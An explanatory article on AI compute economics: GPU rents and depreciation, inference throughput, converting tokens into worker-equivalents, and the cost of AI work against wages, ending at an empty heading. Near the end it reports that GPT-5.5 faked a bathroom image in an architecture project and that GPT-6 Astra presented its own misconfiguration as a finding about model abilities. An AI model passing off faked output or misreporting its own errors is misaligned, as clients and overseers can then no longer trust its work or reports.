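Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX rents out chips and also wants to rent more, says that rents are falling only for small blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips and are still rising for large, well-connected blocks. SpaceX's own prices support only his claim about small blocks. The company cut the rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to $10–12, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*. But it was also offering a block of about 50,000 H200s, which Anthropic reportedly did not want to keep, at around $5 an hour, well below Ornn's $6.53. H200s are older chips, so rents for large blocks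 of GB300s may still be stronger.

### Three years or six

Owners of AI chips commonly write them off in equal yearly amounts over six years. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, says that the chips are worth using for three years at most and that the longer schedule inflates profits. For $60,000 of server equipment, the yearly charge is $10,000 over six years and $20,000 over three.

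According to Blockworks' *Friday charts*, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, answered that six-year-old A100 chips were still running at full utilisation. That shows the chips can physically last that long, but Burry's complaint is about how much they earn.

His case rests on how quickly new chips improve. The computing power that a dollar buys has recently been doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI. Most of that improvement came from new chip models, since the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. If customers can get as many new chips as they like, nobody will pay more for an old chip than the same computing costs on a new one. Dylan Patel calculated that, in that case, an H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would bring in $1 an hour in 2026 and 70 cents in 2027.

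That has not happened so far. In April 2026 the H100 rented for more than twice the predicted dollar an hour. Patel argues that customers cannot get enough new chips, so the rent depends on what an old chip can still do, and better models have increased that. An H100 produces more text per hour with GPT-5.4 than it did with GPT-4, and the text is better. He concludes that an H100 is worth more than it was three years ago. His own firm's figures don't fully support this, since rents on one-year contracts in April were still below those of early 2023.

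They do count against a three-year life. Some customers have renewed H100 contracts at the rates they agreed two or three years earlier. Patel has seen AI companies rent two-year-old H100s for another two to three years at up to $2.40 an hour, so those chips will have earned good money for four or five years. CoreWeave has even rented out A100s, which are a generation older, for three more years. Before the shortage, rents fell about as fast as a six-year life would imply. The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract fell by about 44% between early 2023 and October 2025. If it had fallen in a straight line to zero over six years, it would have dropped 42% in that time, compared with 83% if it had fallen to zero over three years.

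A rent that follows the six-year line does not fully justify depreciating a chip over six years, though. *Mind The GAAP Again* (DSHR, 2026) shows this with Bitcoin-mining machines, whose remaining earnings shrink faster than their book value. Suppose a chip's rent falls in a straight line to zero over six years. After three years, the accounts still value the chip at half its price, but only a quarter of its lifetime rent remains. Ornn's data put October rents 9% to 143% above a six-year line, but for this reason they support six-year depreciation less than they appear to.

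The full cost of $3.50 an hour for a GB300 assumes that the chip earns the same amount every year. If rents fell so that its income after running costs dropped by a third each year, in line with the trend in performance per dollar, the owner would need about $5.80 an hour in the first year to break even over five years, and would get about $1.65 an hour in the fifth.

The length of a chip's life therefore matters most to owners who charge low rents on long contracts. At November's spot rent of $7.19 an hour and 90% use, a chip that cost $92,000 would earn back its price in about 21 months, before interest. At late-2026 list prices for the server, payback would take two and a half to three and a half years.

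## How many AI workers a chip can run

An H100 can do about five hours of skilled work per hour of running time on tasks that AI can handle, according to the middle estimate for OpenAI's chips in late 2025. Shulman assumed one hour. Estimates range from about a quarter of an hour to 200 hours because there is no agreed way to compare a model's output with a person's. This number is q in the payback formula, so a tenfold error in it changes the payback time by at least a factor of ten.

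### How a model answers a request

A language model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once and store intermediate results for each token, called "keys" and "values", in a KV cache. This cache saves the chips from processing the earlier text again for every new token. During decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the model's weights and the KV cache from memory.

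Both stages involve calculating and moving data, which can go on side by side. Each stage therefore takes about as long as the slower of the two:

time = the larger of (operations ÷ operations per second) and (bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) applies this rule to both stages. In prefill, the chips fetch the weights once and use them on thousands of tokens, so calculation speed limits them. In decoding, they fetch the weights again for every token and do little calculation with them, so memory traffic is the limit.

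Operators make decoding affordable by serving many users in one batch. Each time a chip loads the weights, it produces one new token for every user in the batch. Users can't share a KV cache the way they share the weights, because each has a different text.

For B users with prompts of n tokens, the two times are roughly

time to read the prompts = B × n × f ÷ C

time to write one token for every user = (M + B × L × k) ÷ W

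Here f is the number of operations per token, and C is the number of operations the chips can do per second. M is the size of the weights in bytes, L is the number of tokens in each user's text so far, k is the number of bytes of KV cache per token, and W is the number of bytes the chips can fetch per second. The model does two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each weight it uses on a token. It also compares each token with the ones before it, so f grows as the text gets longer.

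### A worked case

Epoch AI's example is Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, running on a rack of 72 GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes and the rack can read 576 terabytes a second from memory, so loading them once takes 0.87 milliseconds.

For a request with an 8,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, reading the prompt takes 1 millisecond of calculation per user. To write the answer, the rack loads the weights a thousand times, which takes 868 milliseconds however many users there are. Loading the KV cache adds half a millisecond per user.

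Operators can also overlap the two stages. While the chips wait for the data to write one group's answers, they can calculate the next group's prompts. The time for a full cycle, in milliseconds, is then the larger of all the calculation and all the data movement:

cycle time = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

The 1.5 includes half a millisecond of calculation for writing the answer. The formula gives these speeds:

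| Users in the batch | Cycle time | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 870 | 1.3 seconds | 667,000 | 770 |
| 2,000 | 3.0 seconds | 667,000 | 330 |

With 870 users, the rack produces 580 times as much text as with one, and each user gets two thirds of the speed a lone user would. Beyond that point, calculation is the limit, so adding users only slows everyone's answers.

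Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs of a near-identical model and found that chips reached about 65% of their stated calculating speed and 30% of their stated memory speed, with a further delay of 5 milliseconds per token. But most providers probably use speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. This raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. After both adjustments, a GB200 rack generates about 400,000 tokens a second.

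By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s, roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6 and every user got at least 35 tokens a second, their combined output would depend on the length of the prompts:

| Prompt, with a 1,000-token answer | Tokens written per second, all chips | Per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 5,900 |
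| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 1,800 |
| 128,000 tokens | 0.5 billion | 150 |

The best closed models would probably generate fewer tokens on the same chips. Their sizes are secret, but Epoch AI guesses from prices that GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading model in April 2026, is considerably larger than Kimi K2.6.

### Why agents are expensive to serve

Agents are at the costly end of that table because their context keeps growing. An agent fixing a software bug adds every file it opens and every test result to its context. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf* tests hardware by replaying coding sessions in which the context grows beyond 100,000 tokens.

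A longer context slows both stages. The work of comparing every token with all earlier ones grows with the square of the context length, and the chips must fetch a larger KV cache for each new token. With 25,000-token prompts, Epoch AI's rack reaches its compute limit at 130 users instead of 870.

Still, half a billion tokens a second is too low an estimate for agents. Epoch AI treats every request as a single exchange, so it assumes the chips read all 128,000 tokens from scratch to write 1,000. A real agent resends almost the same text at every step, so the chips can reuse the KV cache from earlier steps. On OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, over 85% of agents' tokens came from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. One consultancy found that 96% of its own agents' input was old conversation,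 and SemiAnalysis notes that the cached share of the input approaches 100% as a session goes on.

The formulas above can show how much this helps. Kimi K2.6 needs 35 kilobytes of KV cache per token, or 4.5 gigabytes for a 128,000-token context. At 35 tokens a second, the rack has 28.6 milliseconds to write one token for everybody. The fixed delay takes 5 of them and loading the weights takes 2.9, at the memory speed that Epoch AI found in practice. Each agent's cache then takes 0.026 milliseconds:

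(28.6 − 5 − 2.9) ÷ 0.026 ≈ 800 agents

Together they generate 28,000 tokens a second. All the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 would generate 1.3 billion tokens a second, before any gain from speculative decoding. This is more than twice Epoch AI's figure, but a fifteenth of what the same chips could generate with short prompts.

Running agents faster also reduces the number a rack can serve. If every agent must get 70 tokens a second, the same rack can serve only about 250 of them, and its total output falls by almost 40%. The number of agents a chip can run therefore depends on how fast each must run, even when the model and context length are fixed.

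Reading a prompt and writing an answer strain different parts of a chip, so some companies now use a different chip for each. Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* describes a system that Amazon released in limited preview on December 1, 2026. An ordinary Trainium3 reads the prompt, and a second chip, with very fast memory built into the processor, writes the answer. Amazon's Ergo model writes just over 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. Amazon also reports that a new number format for its next chip, Trainium4, made the KV cache 3.5 times smaller in internal tests without making the model's answers worse. That reduction would let the rack in the example serve about 2,800 agents instead of 800, if nothing else became the limit.

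### Agents per megawatt

AA-AgentPerf measures serving capacity directly. It replays recorded coding sessions on real hardware and adds agents until the system can no longer answer each of them fast enough. Artificial Analysis considers the number of agents per megawatt the most important result because power is in short supply. The power figure comes from measurements of each chip during the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*. Requests range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000.

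Nvidia says that its GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the older H200 when both run the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. A megawatt supports about 714 chips of the H200's generation but only 480 GB300s, so each GB300 would serve up to about 30 times as many agents as an H200.

That is far more than the eightfold advantage in the index that Li (2026) developed for Epoch AI in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Nvidia chose its best case, at one required speed. An older chip that can barely reach the required speed can serve very few agents at once, so a strict speed requirement makes the newer chip look much better. The gap is probably much smaller for customers who can wait for their answers.

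### From tokens to workers

A count of tokens or agents doesn't measure how much human work they amount to. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tried several ways to make this conversion for OpenAI. They estimated that the company had 480,000 H100-equivalents for inference in October 2025, which could do about 10^25 useful operations a day, roughly an eighth of the chips' theoretical peak.

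The oldest way to convert chips into AI workers is to divide the chips' computing power by that of a human brain. If a brain does 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips matched 116,000 brains, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. It took about four H100s to match one brain. Shulman assumed it would take one, and the estimates differ mainly because chips in use fall far short of their peak performance.

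Nobody knows the brain's real figure with any confidence. The same chips would match over a million brains if it were 10^14, but fewer than 12,000 if it were 10^16. The method also assumes that a model needs as many operations as a brain to do the same work, and there is no particular reason it should.

The other two conversions need a count of tokens. Denain and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. As a check, they multiplied ChatGPT's 4 billion daily messages by 4,000 tokens each and added a quarter for business customers, which gave 20 trillion. Their combined estimate was 19 trillion, but it is partly based on what customers used, so the chips may have been able to produce more.

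One way to turn tokens into workers is to use the speed of human thought. People think at about 380 words a minute, which over an eight-hour day comes to around 240,000 tokens:

19 trillion ÷ 240,000 ≈ 80 million workers

This is hundreds of times the brain-based figure because the model uses so little computation per word. To keep up with a person's thinking, GPT-5 would need to produce about 8.4 tokens a second, which takes 1 to 5 trillion operations a second. A brain does 200 to 1,200 times as many, if the estimate of 10^15 operations a second is right.

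This conversion wrongly treats a token from GPT-5 as equal to a token of human thought. GPT-5 can translate a text using far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would take, but on many other tasks it needs more.

The last of the three uses tasks that both people and models have done. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, knows how long each of its software tasks takes a person. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day of such tasks would therefore take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's 19 trillion would be enough for 2.4 to 24 million workers.

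This is the best of the three conversions because it starts from finished work. But it covers only software tasks with a clear end, and even there the number of tokens varies tenfold. Newer models may also use more or fewer tokens than GPT-5 did.

Denain and colleagues combined the two token-based conversions into a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from timed tasks and far below 80 million. Dividing the hours of work by the hours of chip time gives q for each conversion:

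| Conversion | Workers at OpenAI | Hours of work per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Brain operations | 100,000 | 0.24 |
| Human thinking speed | 80 million | 55 |
| Timed tasks | 2.4–24 million | 1.7–17 |
| Combined median | 7 million | 4.9 |
| Combined 90% range | 400,000–300 million | 0.3–210 |

The brain-based figure of 100,000 workers is 70 times smaller than the article's own estimate of 7 million, not around 500 times smaller as the article states. A ratio of 500 would fit an estimate of 50 million workers, and the article's abstract has "tens of millions", so the 500 may be left over from an earlier version.

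Even a factor of 70 overstates the gap, because the brain method counts brains that run day and night, whereas the token methods count people who work eight hours a day. The 116,000 brains would therefore do the work of about 350,000 such people, and 7 million is only 20 times that.

The estimate is now over a year old. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, the same method would give about 28 million workers for October 2026. This assumes that OpenAI still uses the same share of its chips for inference and that its models need the same amount of computation per hour of work.

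If a chip costs $30,000 and an hour of work earns $100, the chip pays for itself in 52 days even at the lowest figure in the table, 0.24, and in two and a half days at the middle figure. Shulman's conclusion therefore doesn't depend on his having matched chips to brains correctly. But customers could rent an H100 for less than $3 an hour in October 2026, so its owner was not receiving $100 for each hour of work.

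### Memory per running agent

The fourth way to count AI workers is by how many agents fit in a chip's memory. A GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory. The weights of Kimi K2.6 take up half a terabyte, and the rest can hold about 2,900 agents with contexts of 128,000 tokens, or 40 per chip. A GB300 rack has 20.7 terabytes and can hold about 4,500 agents.

These are counts of open sessions, most of which would have to be idle. Both racks fetch data at the same speed, so by the earlier calculation only about 800 agents on either can write at 35 tokens a second. The GB300's extra memory is useful for keeping the caches of waiting agents ready for when they resume.

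Combining the 800 writing agents with METR's timed tasks gives another estimate of q. The agents produce 28,000 tokens a second on 72 chips, or 1.4 million tokens per chip-hour. At 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, one GB200 does 1.4 to 14 hours of work per hour. A GB200 has about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so an H100-equivalent does 0.6 to 6 hours of work per hour.

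The range overlaps with the 1.7 to 17 hours for OpenAI but is lower, probably in part because most ChatGPT messages are much shorter than 128,000 tokens. Both estimates use METR's token counts, so their agreement is a check only on the hardware side of the calculation.

### Agents on the chips shipped through 2027

In October 2026, Epoch AI made a much larger estimate based on memory. *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?*, which is summarised in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, estimates that these chips could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, or billions using efficient open models.

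In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many AI agents the industry's chips could run. They started with projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because this memory limits how many AI chips the industry can make. They calculated how many GB300s the memory could equip, then multiplied by the number of agents one GB300 can run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex.

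Estimates of how many agents a chip can run come from serving tests and from the cost of an hour of an agent's time. Outsiders can run these tests on open models but not closed ones, which is probably part of why the estimates for frontier models vary so widely.

The calculation gives about 1.9 billion agents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public. That is 11 to 58 times as many as frontier models allow on the same hardware, so the choice of model affects the estimate far more than the remaining uncertainty about memory shipments does. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, calls nearly 2 billion the upper bound. It is an upper bound only in that it assumes a model that needs little compute, since Li and Bye used their central estimate of the hardware.

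These figures all assume that the hardware runs only agents, but companies also use chips to train models, run experiments and answer ordinary chatbot questions. In a separate revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume that only 20% of the computing power serves paying customers. That share of the hardware could run between 7 and 34 million frontier agents. Delays in building data centres could also keep some of the chips out of use after 2027.

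Li and Bye then convert the number of agents into an equivalent number of full-time employees. A week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, so an agent that runs nonstop works as many hours as 4.2 employees. The 33 to 171 million frontier agents would work as many hours as 140 to 700 million employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The 1.9 billion cheaper agents would work as many hours as 8 billion employees.

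### Why a running agent is not a worker

An hour of an agent's time and an hour of a person's time can produce very different amounts of work. To get from concurrent agents to worker-equivalents, the count needs two more factors:

worker-equivalents = agents × 4.2 × share of time spent working × speed compared with a person

Speed is the harder factor to estimate. At 35 tokens a second, an agent writes about four times as fast as a person thinks. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for METR tasks that take a person about an hour. Writing that many tokens at 35 a second takes between 48 minutes and 8 hours, so the agent finishes work somewhere between slightly faster than a person and eight times slower. If it never pauses, it equals 0.5 to 5.3 worker-equivalents. At Ergo's 400 tokens a second, the same tasks would take 4 to 42 minutes.

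The chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million frontier agents. At these speeds, those agents would amount to between 17 million and 900 million worker-equivalents, if they generate 35 tokens a second and need as many tokens as GPT-5 did.

Speed also depends on the kind of work. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's chips could run 6.8 million "digital employees", each producing as much code and text as 10 to 100 people. But when an agent operates desktop software, it is no faster than a person. It takes 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps to finish the same task, and each step gets slower as the session goes on.

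Some forecasts give the number of copies and their speed separately, which makes the count less ambiguous. Dean expected that by the end of 2027 a leading AI company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each at 50 times human thinking speed. Together they would think as many words per hour as 50 million people. The company could instead run more copies at a lower speed, which would raise the number of agents but hardly change the amount of work done.

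Waiting time depends on what the agent is doing. AA-AgentPerf simulates pauses while the agent's tools run, with a median of one second. An agent that writes 1,000 tokens at 35 a second and then waits one second is busy 97% of the time. If it instead waits five minutes for software tests to finish, it is busy 9% of the time. Operators can give the idle processor time to other agents, but they must keep the waiting agent's cache in scarce memory, move it to slower storage, or have the chips read the whole context again later.

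The definition of one agent is also loose. According to SemiAnalysis, a coding session often launches several short-lived sub-agents that each do part of the job. A count of concurrent agents would include all of them, although a manager would see one worker doing one task.

AI agents still can't do some work, no matter how many of them are running. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Epoch gave its own staff's tasks to six models in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and none met its standard for an employee. If AI can do 80% of the tasks in a job, adding agents doesn't help with the other 20%, so an employer still needs a person for those.

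Even on work they can do, a million agents may get less than a million times as much done as one agent. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from experiments with groups of agents that adding agents speeds up work on many separate problems but helps less and less on a single hard problem. His evidence on large groups is thin, since he extrapolates to a billion agents from experiments with far fewer. The limit matters more in research, where people often need one result before they know what to try next, than in jobs like answering customers' emails, where each agent can handle a different customer.

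## What an hour of AI work costs against a human wage

An AI agent can do an hour's worth of routine programming for roughly $1 to $30, compared with $50 to $150 for an engineer. On most freelance projects and office assignments, though, even the best models usually produce work that a client or employer would reject. The cost of usable work then depends more on how many attempts are acceptable and how long someone needs to check them than on the price of each attempt.

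### From the price of a token to the cost of an hour

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million tokens it reads and $20 per million it writes, according to Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*. At those prices, one attempt at a task would cost $4 if the agent reads 500,000 tokens and writes 100,000.

To get the cost of an AI work-hour, the employer has to spread the cost of every attempt and every check over the work that passes:

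cost of an AI work-hour = (a + v) ÷ (s × t)

Here a is the cost of an attempt, v the cost of checking it, s the share of attempts that pass, and t the number of hours the task takes a person.

Suppose a person does a task in an hour for $60. An AI attempt costs $5, and the same person needs six minutes, or $6 in wages, to check it. A hundred attempts with checking cost $1,100. If half of them pass, the employer gets 50 hours of work at $22 each. If only ten pass, each hour costs $110, although the price per token is the same.

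### When trying AI first saves money

Suppose the employer lets the AI attempt every task and has a person redo whatever fails. If the person's work costs h per task, the average task costs

a + v + (1 − s) × h

Doing everything by hand costs h. The AI saves money if the first amount is smaller, which simplifies to

a + v < s × h

The employer pays for the AI's attempt and the check every time, but saves the cost of a person's work only when the attempt passes. In the example, the attempt and check cost $11 and the person's work costs $60, so using the AI saves money only if it succeeds more than about 18% of the time. The average task costs $41 at a 50% success rate and $17 at 90%.

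The threshold is the same if the AI retries until an attempt passes, because each accepted result then costs (a + v) ÷ s. This formula assumes each attempt has the same chance of success, but a model that has failed once often fails again for the same reason.

The rule also treats a failed attempt as worthless, which can make AI look worse than it is. If a person can repair a failed draft in half the time it would take to start again, the average task costs $41 even when no attempt ever passes. Errors that slip through the check have the opposite effect. If the AI succeeds half the time, the check misses one failure in ten, and each missed failure does $1,000 of damage, the average cost rises to $88, well above the person's $60. (People make costly mistakes too, and a full comparison would count them.)

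It is harder for an AI agent to save money on longer tasks because it is more likely to fail. The online essay *Agent economics* uses a rule that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in every minute of a task. An agent that succeeds on half of all one-hour tasks would then succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. If the attempt and the check cost $11 per hour of task and a human costs $60, as in the example, the AI saves money on tasks up to 2.4 times as long as those it completes half the time (log₂(60 ÷ 11)). Free tokens would raise that limit only to 3.3 times. Doubling the length of task that the agent completes half the time would double the maximum length of task on which it saves money. The essay concludes that reliability is the only number that matters much.

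A follow-up, *On economics of A(S)I agents*, uses a gentler curve but still finds that giving agents long tasks costs too much, mainly because of human checking. It predicts that employers will prefer short tasks with a check after each one. In the example, a four-hour job costs $240 by hand. Giving the whole job to the agent at once costs $269 on average, because the agent nearly always fails. If the job can be split into four one-hour pieces that someone can check separately, using the agent costs $164.

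### Which wage to compare

The value of h should be what the employer would otherwise pay for the same result. For an employee, that is the full cost of employment, including payroll taxes, insurance and paid leave, which add about 40% to wages in the United States. For a freelancer, it is the amount invoiced. An employer with salaried staff saves money only if it uses the freed hours for something useful or employs fewer people.

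An AI attempt costs about the same in every country, while the cost of human work varies. If checking the result takes a tenth as long as doing the task, AI saves money when its success rate exceeds 10% plus the attempt's cost as a share of the human cost. For a one-hour task and a $5 attempt, that threshold is 13% if an engineer costs $150 an hour, 18% at $60 and 43% at $15.

The checker may also cost more per hour than the person who would have done the work. If only a senior engineer at $150 an hour can judge the $60 task, six minutes of checking costs $15 and the AI has to succeed 33% of the time to break even.

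### What an hour of programming costs

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging costs $1 to $10 with GPT-5 and $50 to $100 with a software engineer. The GPT-5 estimate prices the model's 100,000 to 1 million tokens per METR task at $10 per million, and leaves out failed attempts and checking. The same number of tokens would cost $2 to $20 at Opus 5.5's output price.

The hourly cost of AI work rises steeply when a task is near the limit of what a model can do. Ord examined this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* in December 2025, using METR's timed software tasks. METR describes each model by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model succeeds at 50% of the time. Ord divided the model's cost for a task of that length by the hours it takes a person.

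Ord used a METR chart that plots each model's time horizon against the money spent on each task. He could not use METR's total spending because METR lets each model run until its results stop improving, and often well beyond that. Both of the chart's scales are logarithmic, so every straight line with a slope of one marks a constant hourly cost. Ord moved such a line until it just touched a model's curve. He calls the point where they touch the sweet spot, because the model's work is cheapest per hour there. Beyond it, each extra dollar adds less to the length of task the model can complete.

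The last column below doubles Ord's figures, because half the attempts fail:

| Model and task | Cost per hour of task attempted | Cost per hour that passes, before checking |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, sweet spot | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Grok 4, where its results level off | $13 | $26 |
| GPT-5, 45-minute tasks | $13 | $26 |
| GPT-5, two-hour tasks | $120 | $240 |
| o3, sweet spot | $40 | $80 |
| o3, 90-minute tasks | $350 | $700 |
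| Software engineer | | $120 |

GPT-5 is good value on 45-minute tasks but poor value on two-hour tasks. An attempt costs about $10 on the shorter tasks and $240 on the longer ones, roughly 25 times as much for a task less than three times as long.

Ord considers this moderate evidence that the hourly cost rises as models take on longer tasks. The evidence comes from a handful of models, and the correlation is weak. He also doubts the figures for OpenAI's models, because METR estimated their prices from those of an older model, o1, and the true costs may be several times lower. If o3 cost a quarter as much, an hour of its work on 90-minute tasks would cost $175 instead of $700, which is still more than the engineer costs.

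METR has since compared people and agents on a single open-ended problem. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to speed up a program that contestants had already optimised through 78 record-breaking versions, with a budget of up to $10,000 for each run. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours of work for every 1% of improvement, which costs about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then estimated each model's "expenditure horizon", the amount of spending at which human labour becomes the better buy. The horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300, the price of about 22 hours of an engineer's time. METR calls the human figure very uncertain. Its interviews showed that most of the human hours went into ideas that did not work.

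The agents' advantage lasted at most a few days' worth of human work, on a problem where an automatic test measures every improvement. In most other work, someone also has to judge whether the result is good.

### How often the work is good enough

The Remote Labor Index measures how often a paying client would accept an AI's work. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI result with what a paid professional delivered, and the "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the AI did at least as well.

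When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* by the Center for AI Safety, which built the index with Scale Labs. Fable 5's score is the highest published so far, though Anthropic has since released two newer versions of the model. Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the evaluators had scored only 218 of the projects when the US government restricted access to the model.

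Each agent had a computer with over 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised its drafts, and the first revised them until the critic approved them or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more.

These numbers allow a rough test of the break-even rule. The 240 projects were worth $144,000, or $600 each on average. If the projects that Fable 5 completed were typical, each attempt saved the client an average of 15.8% of $600, or $95. Fable 5 could therefore have lost money on projects where it used its whole budget, even if checking its work cost nothing. The average saving was $50 for Opus 4.8 and $38 for GPT-5.5, and both had spending limits of $50. The centre set the limits high enough that most projects finished below them, so actual costs were lower. A client could also save much more per attempt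 by giving the AI only the kinds of project it is good at.

How long a project takes a person is a poor guide to whether AI can complete it. The success rate did not fall on longer projects, and if anything it rose slightly. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. The rule that the success rate halves with each fixed increase in task length may hold for programming, but it does not hold across this wider range of jobs.

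The centre also tried to replace the human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models almost correctly, but it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people had accepted only 6.3%. If a client had relied on the judge, about two-thirds of the projects they paid for would have been bad. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and the flaws were visible only to someone who opened the 3D model. AI judges, like AI workers, are weak at operating the software needed to do that. For now, much of the cost of checking is therefore a person's time.

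Checking may also take longer as models improve. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work from June 2026, weaker models missed files or produced unusable results, which are easy to spot. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that a reader would notice only by combining several documents, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. The best model, Fable 5, fully solved only 3% of the tasks and cost over $31 a task. The cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost 4 cents a task.

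The test Agents' Last Exam covers 55 occupations that involve no physical work, using tasks from projects that experts had completed. According to the newsletter *AI #172*, Dawn Song, who announced the test, put the cost per task at about $15.70 for Fable 5, $3.80 for GPT-5.5 and $1.33 for the coding model Composer 2.5, and said all three performed similarly. The College Fix's *Far from human level* reports that models scored below 25% on what is apparently the same test, and averaged 2.6% on the hardest tasks.

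Dividing the cost of an attempt by the share that pass gives the cost of one accepted result, before anyone's time for checking:

| Test and model | Cost of an attempt | Share that pass | Cost per accepted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam, Composer 2.5 | $1.33 | about 25% at most | $5 or more |
| Agents' Last Exam, GPT-5.5 | $3.80 | about 25% at most | $15 or more |
| Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 | $15.70 | about 25% at most | $63 or more |
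| Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 | up to $50 | 6.3% | up to $800 |
| Remote Labor Index, Opus 4.8 | up to $50 | 8.3% | up to $600 |
| Remote Labor Index, Fable 5 | up to $150 | 15.8% | up to $950 |
| AA-Briefcase, Fable 5 | over $31 | 3% | over $1,000 |

The rows are not comparable with one another because the tasks differ in size and the standards differ in strictness. An employer might well accept a report that misses one of AA-Briefcase's requirements. A model's cost per task also varies with the prompt, how long the model reasons, how much text it can reuse from its cache and the software around it. For this reason, two comparisons described in eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* gave opposite answers about which of the two models was cheaper.

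Newer models do far better on narrower office tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether an agent can operate desktop programs, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. At a success rate of 72.6%, trying the AI first saves money if the attempt and the check together cost less than about 73 cents for every dollar of human work.

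### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmarks usually consist of tasks that are easy to grade, so Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an early trial in February 2026, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three difficult tasks from his job. The agents failed all three.

The larger follow-up test had 11 tasks, including designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Mantell and Stewart write in *The Epoch Brief* that each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. The graders applied the same requirements they would to a colleague's work.

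In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, count that as failure, because Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every one of those results if a person had submitted it. Some of the errors were serious. In a trial experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models' abilities.

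Hong repeated the test in November (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). All six models failed, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch AI's general index of model capabilities.

The result slightly understates what the models can do, because the test excludes work that AI already does well. Hong and colleagues removed a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Work that meets 65% of the requirements can also save time if a person finishes it. The time saved depends on what is missing. The models mostly failed at the parts that needed judgement, and replacing the premise of a bad experiment can take as long as designing a new one.

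### Why AI gets cheaper and dearer at the same time

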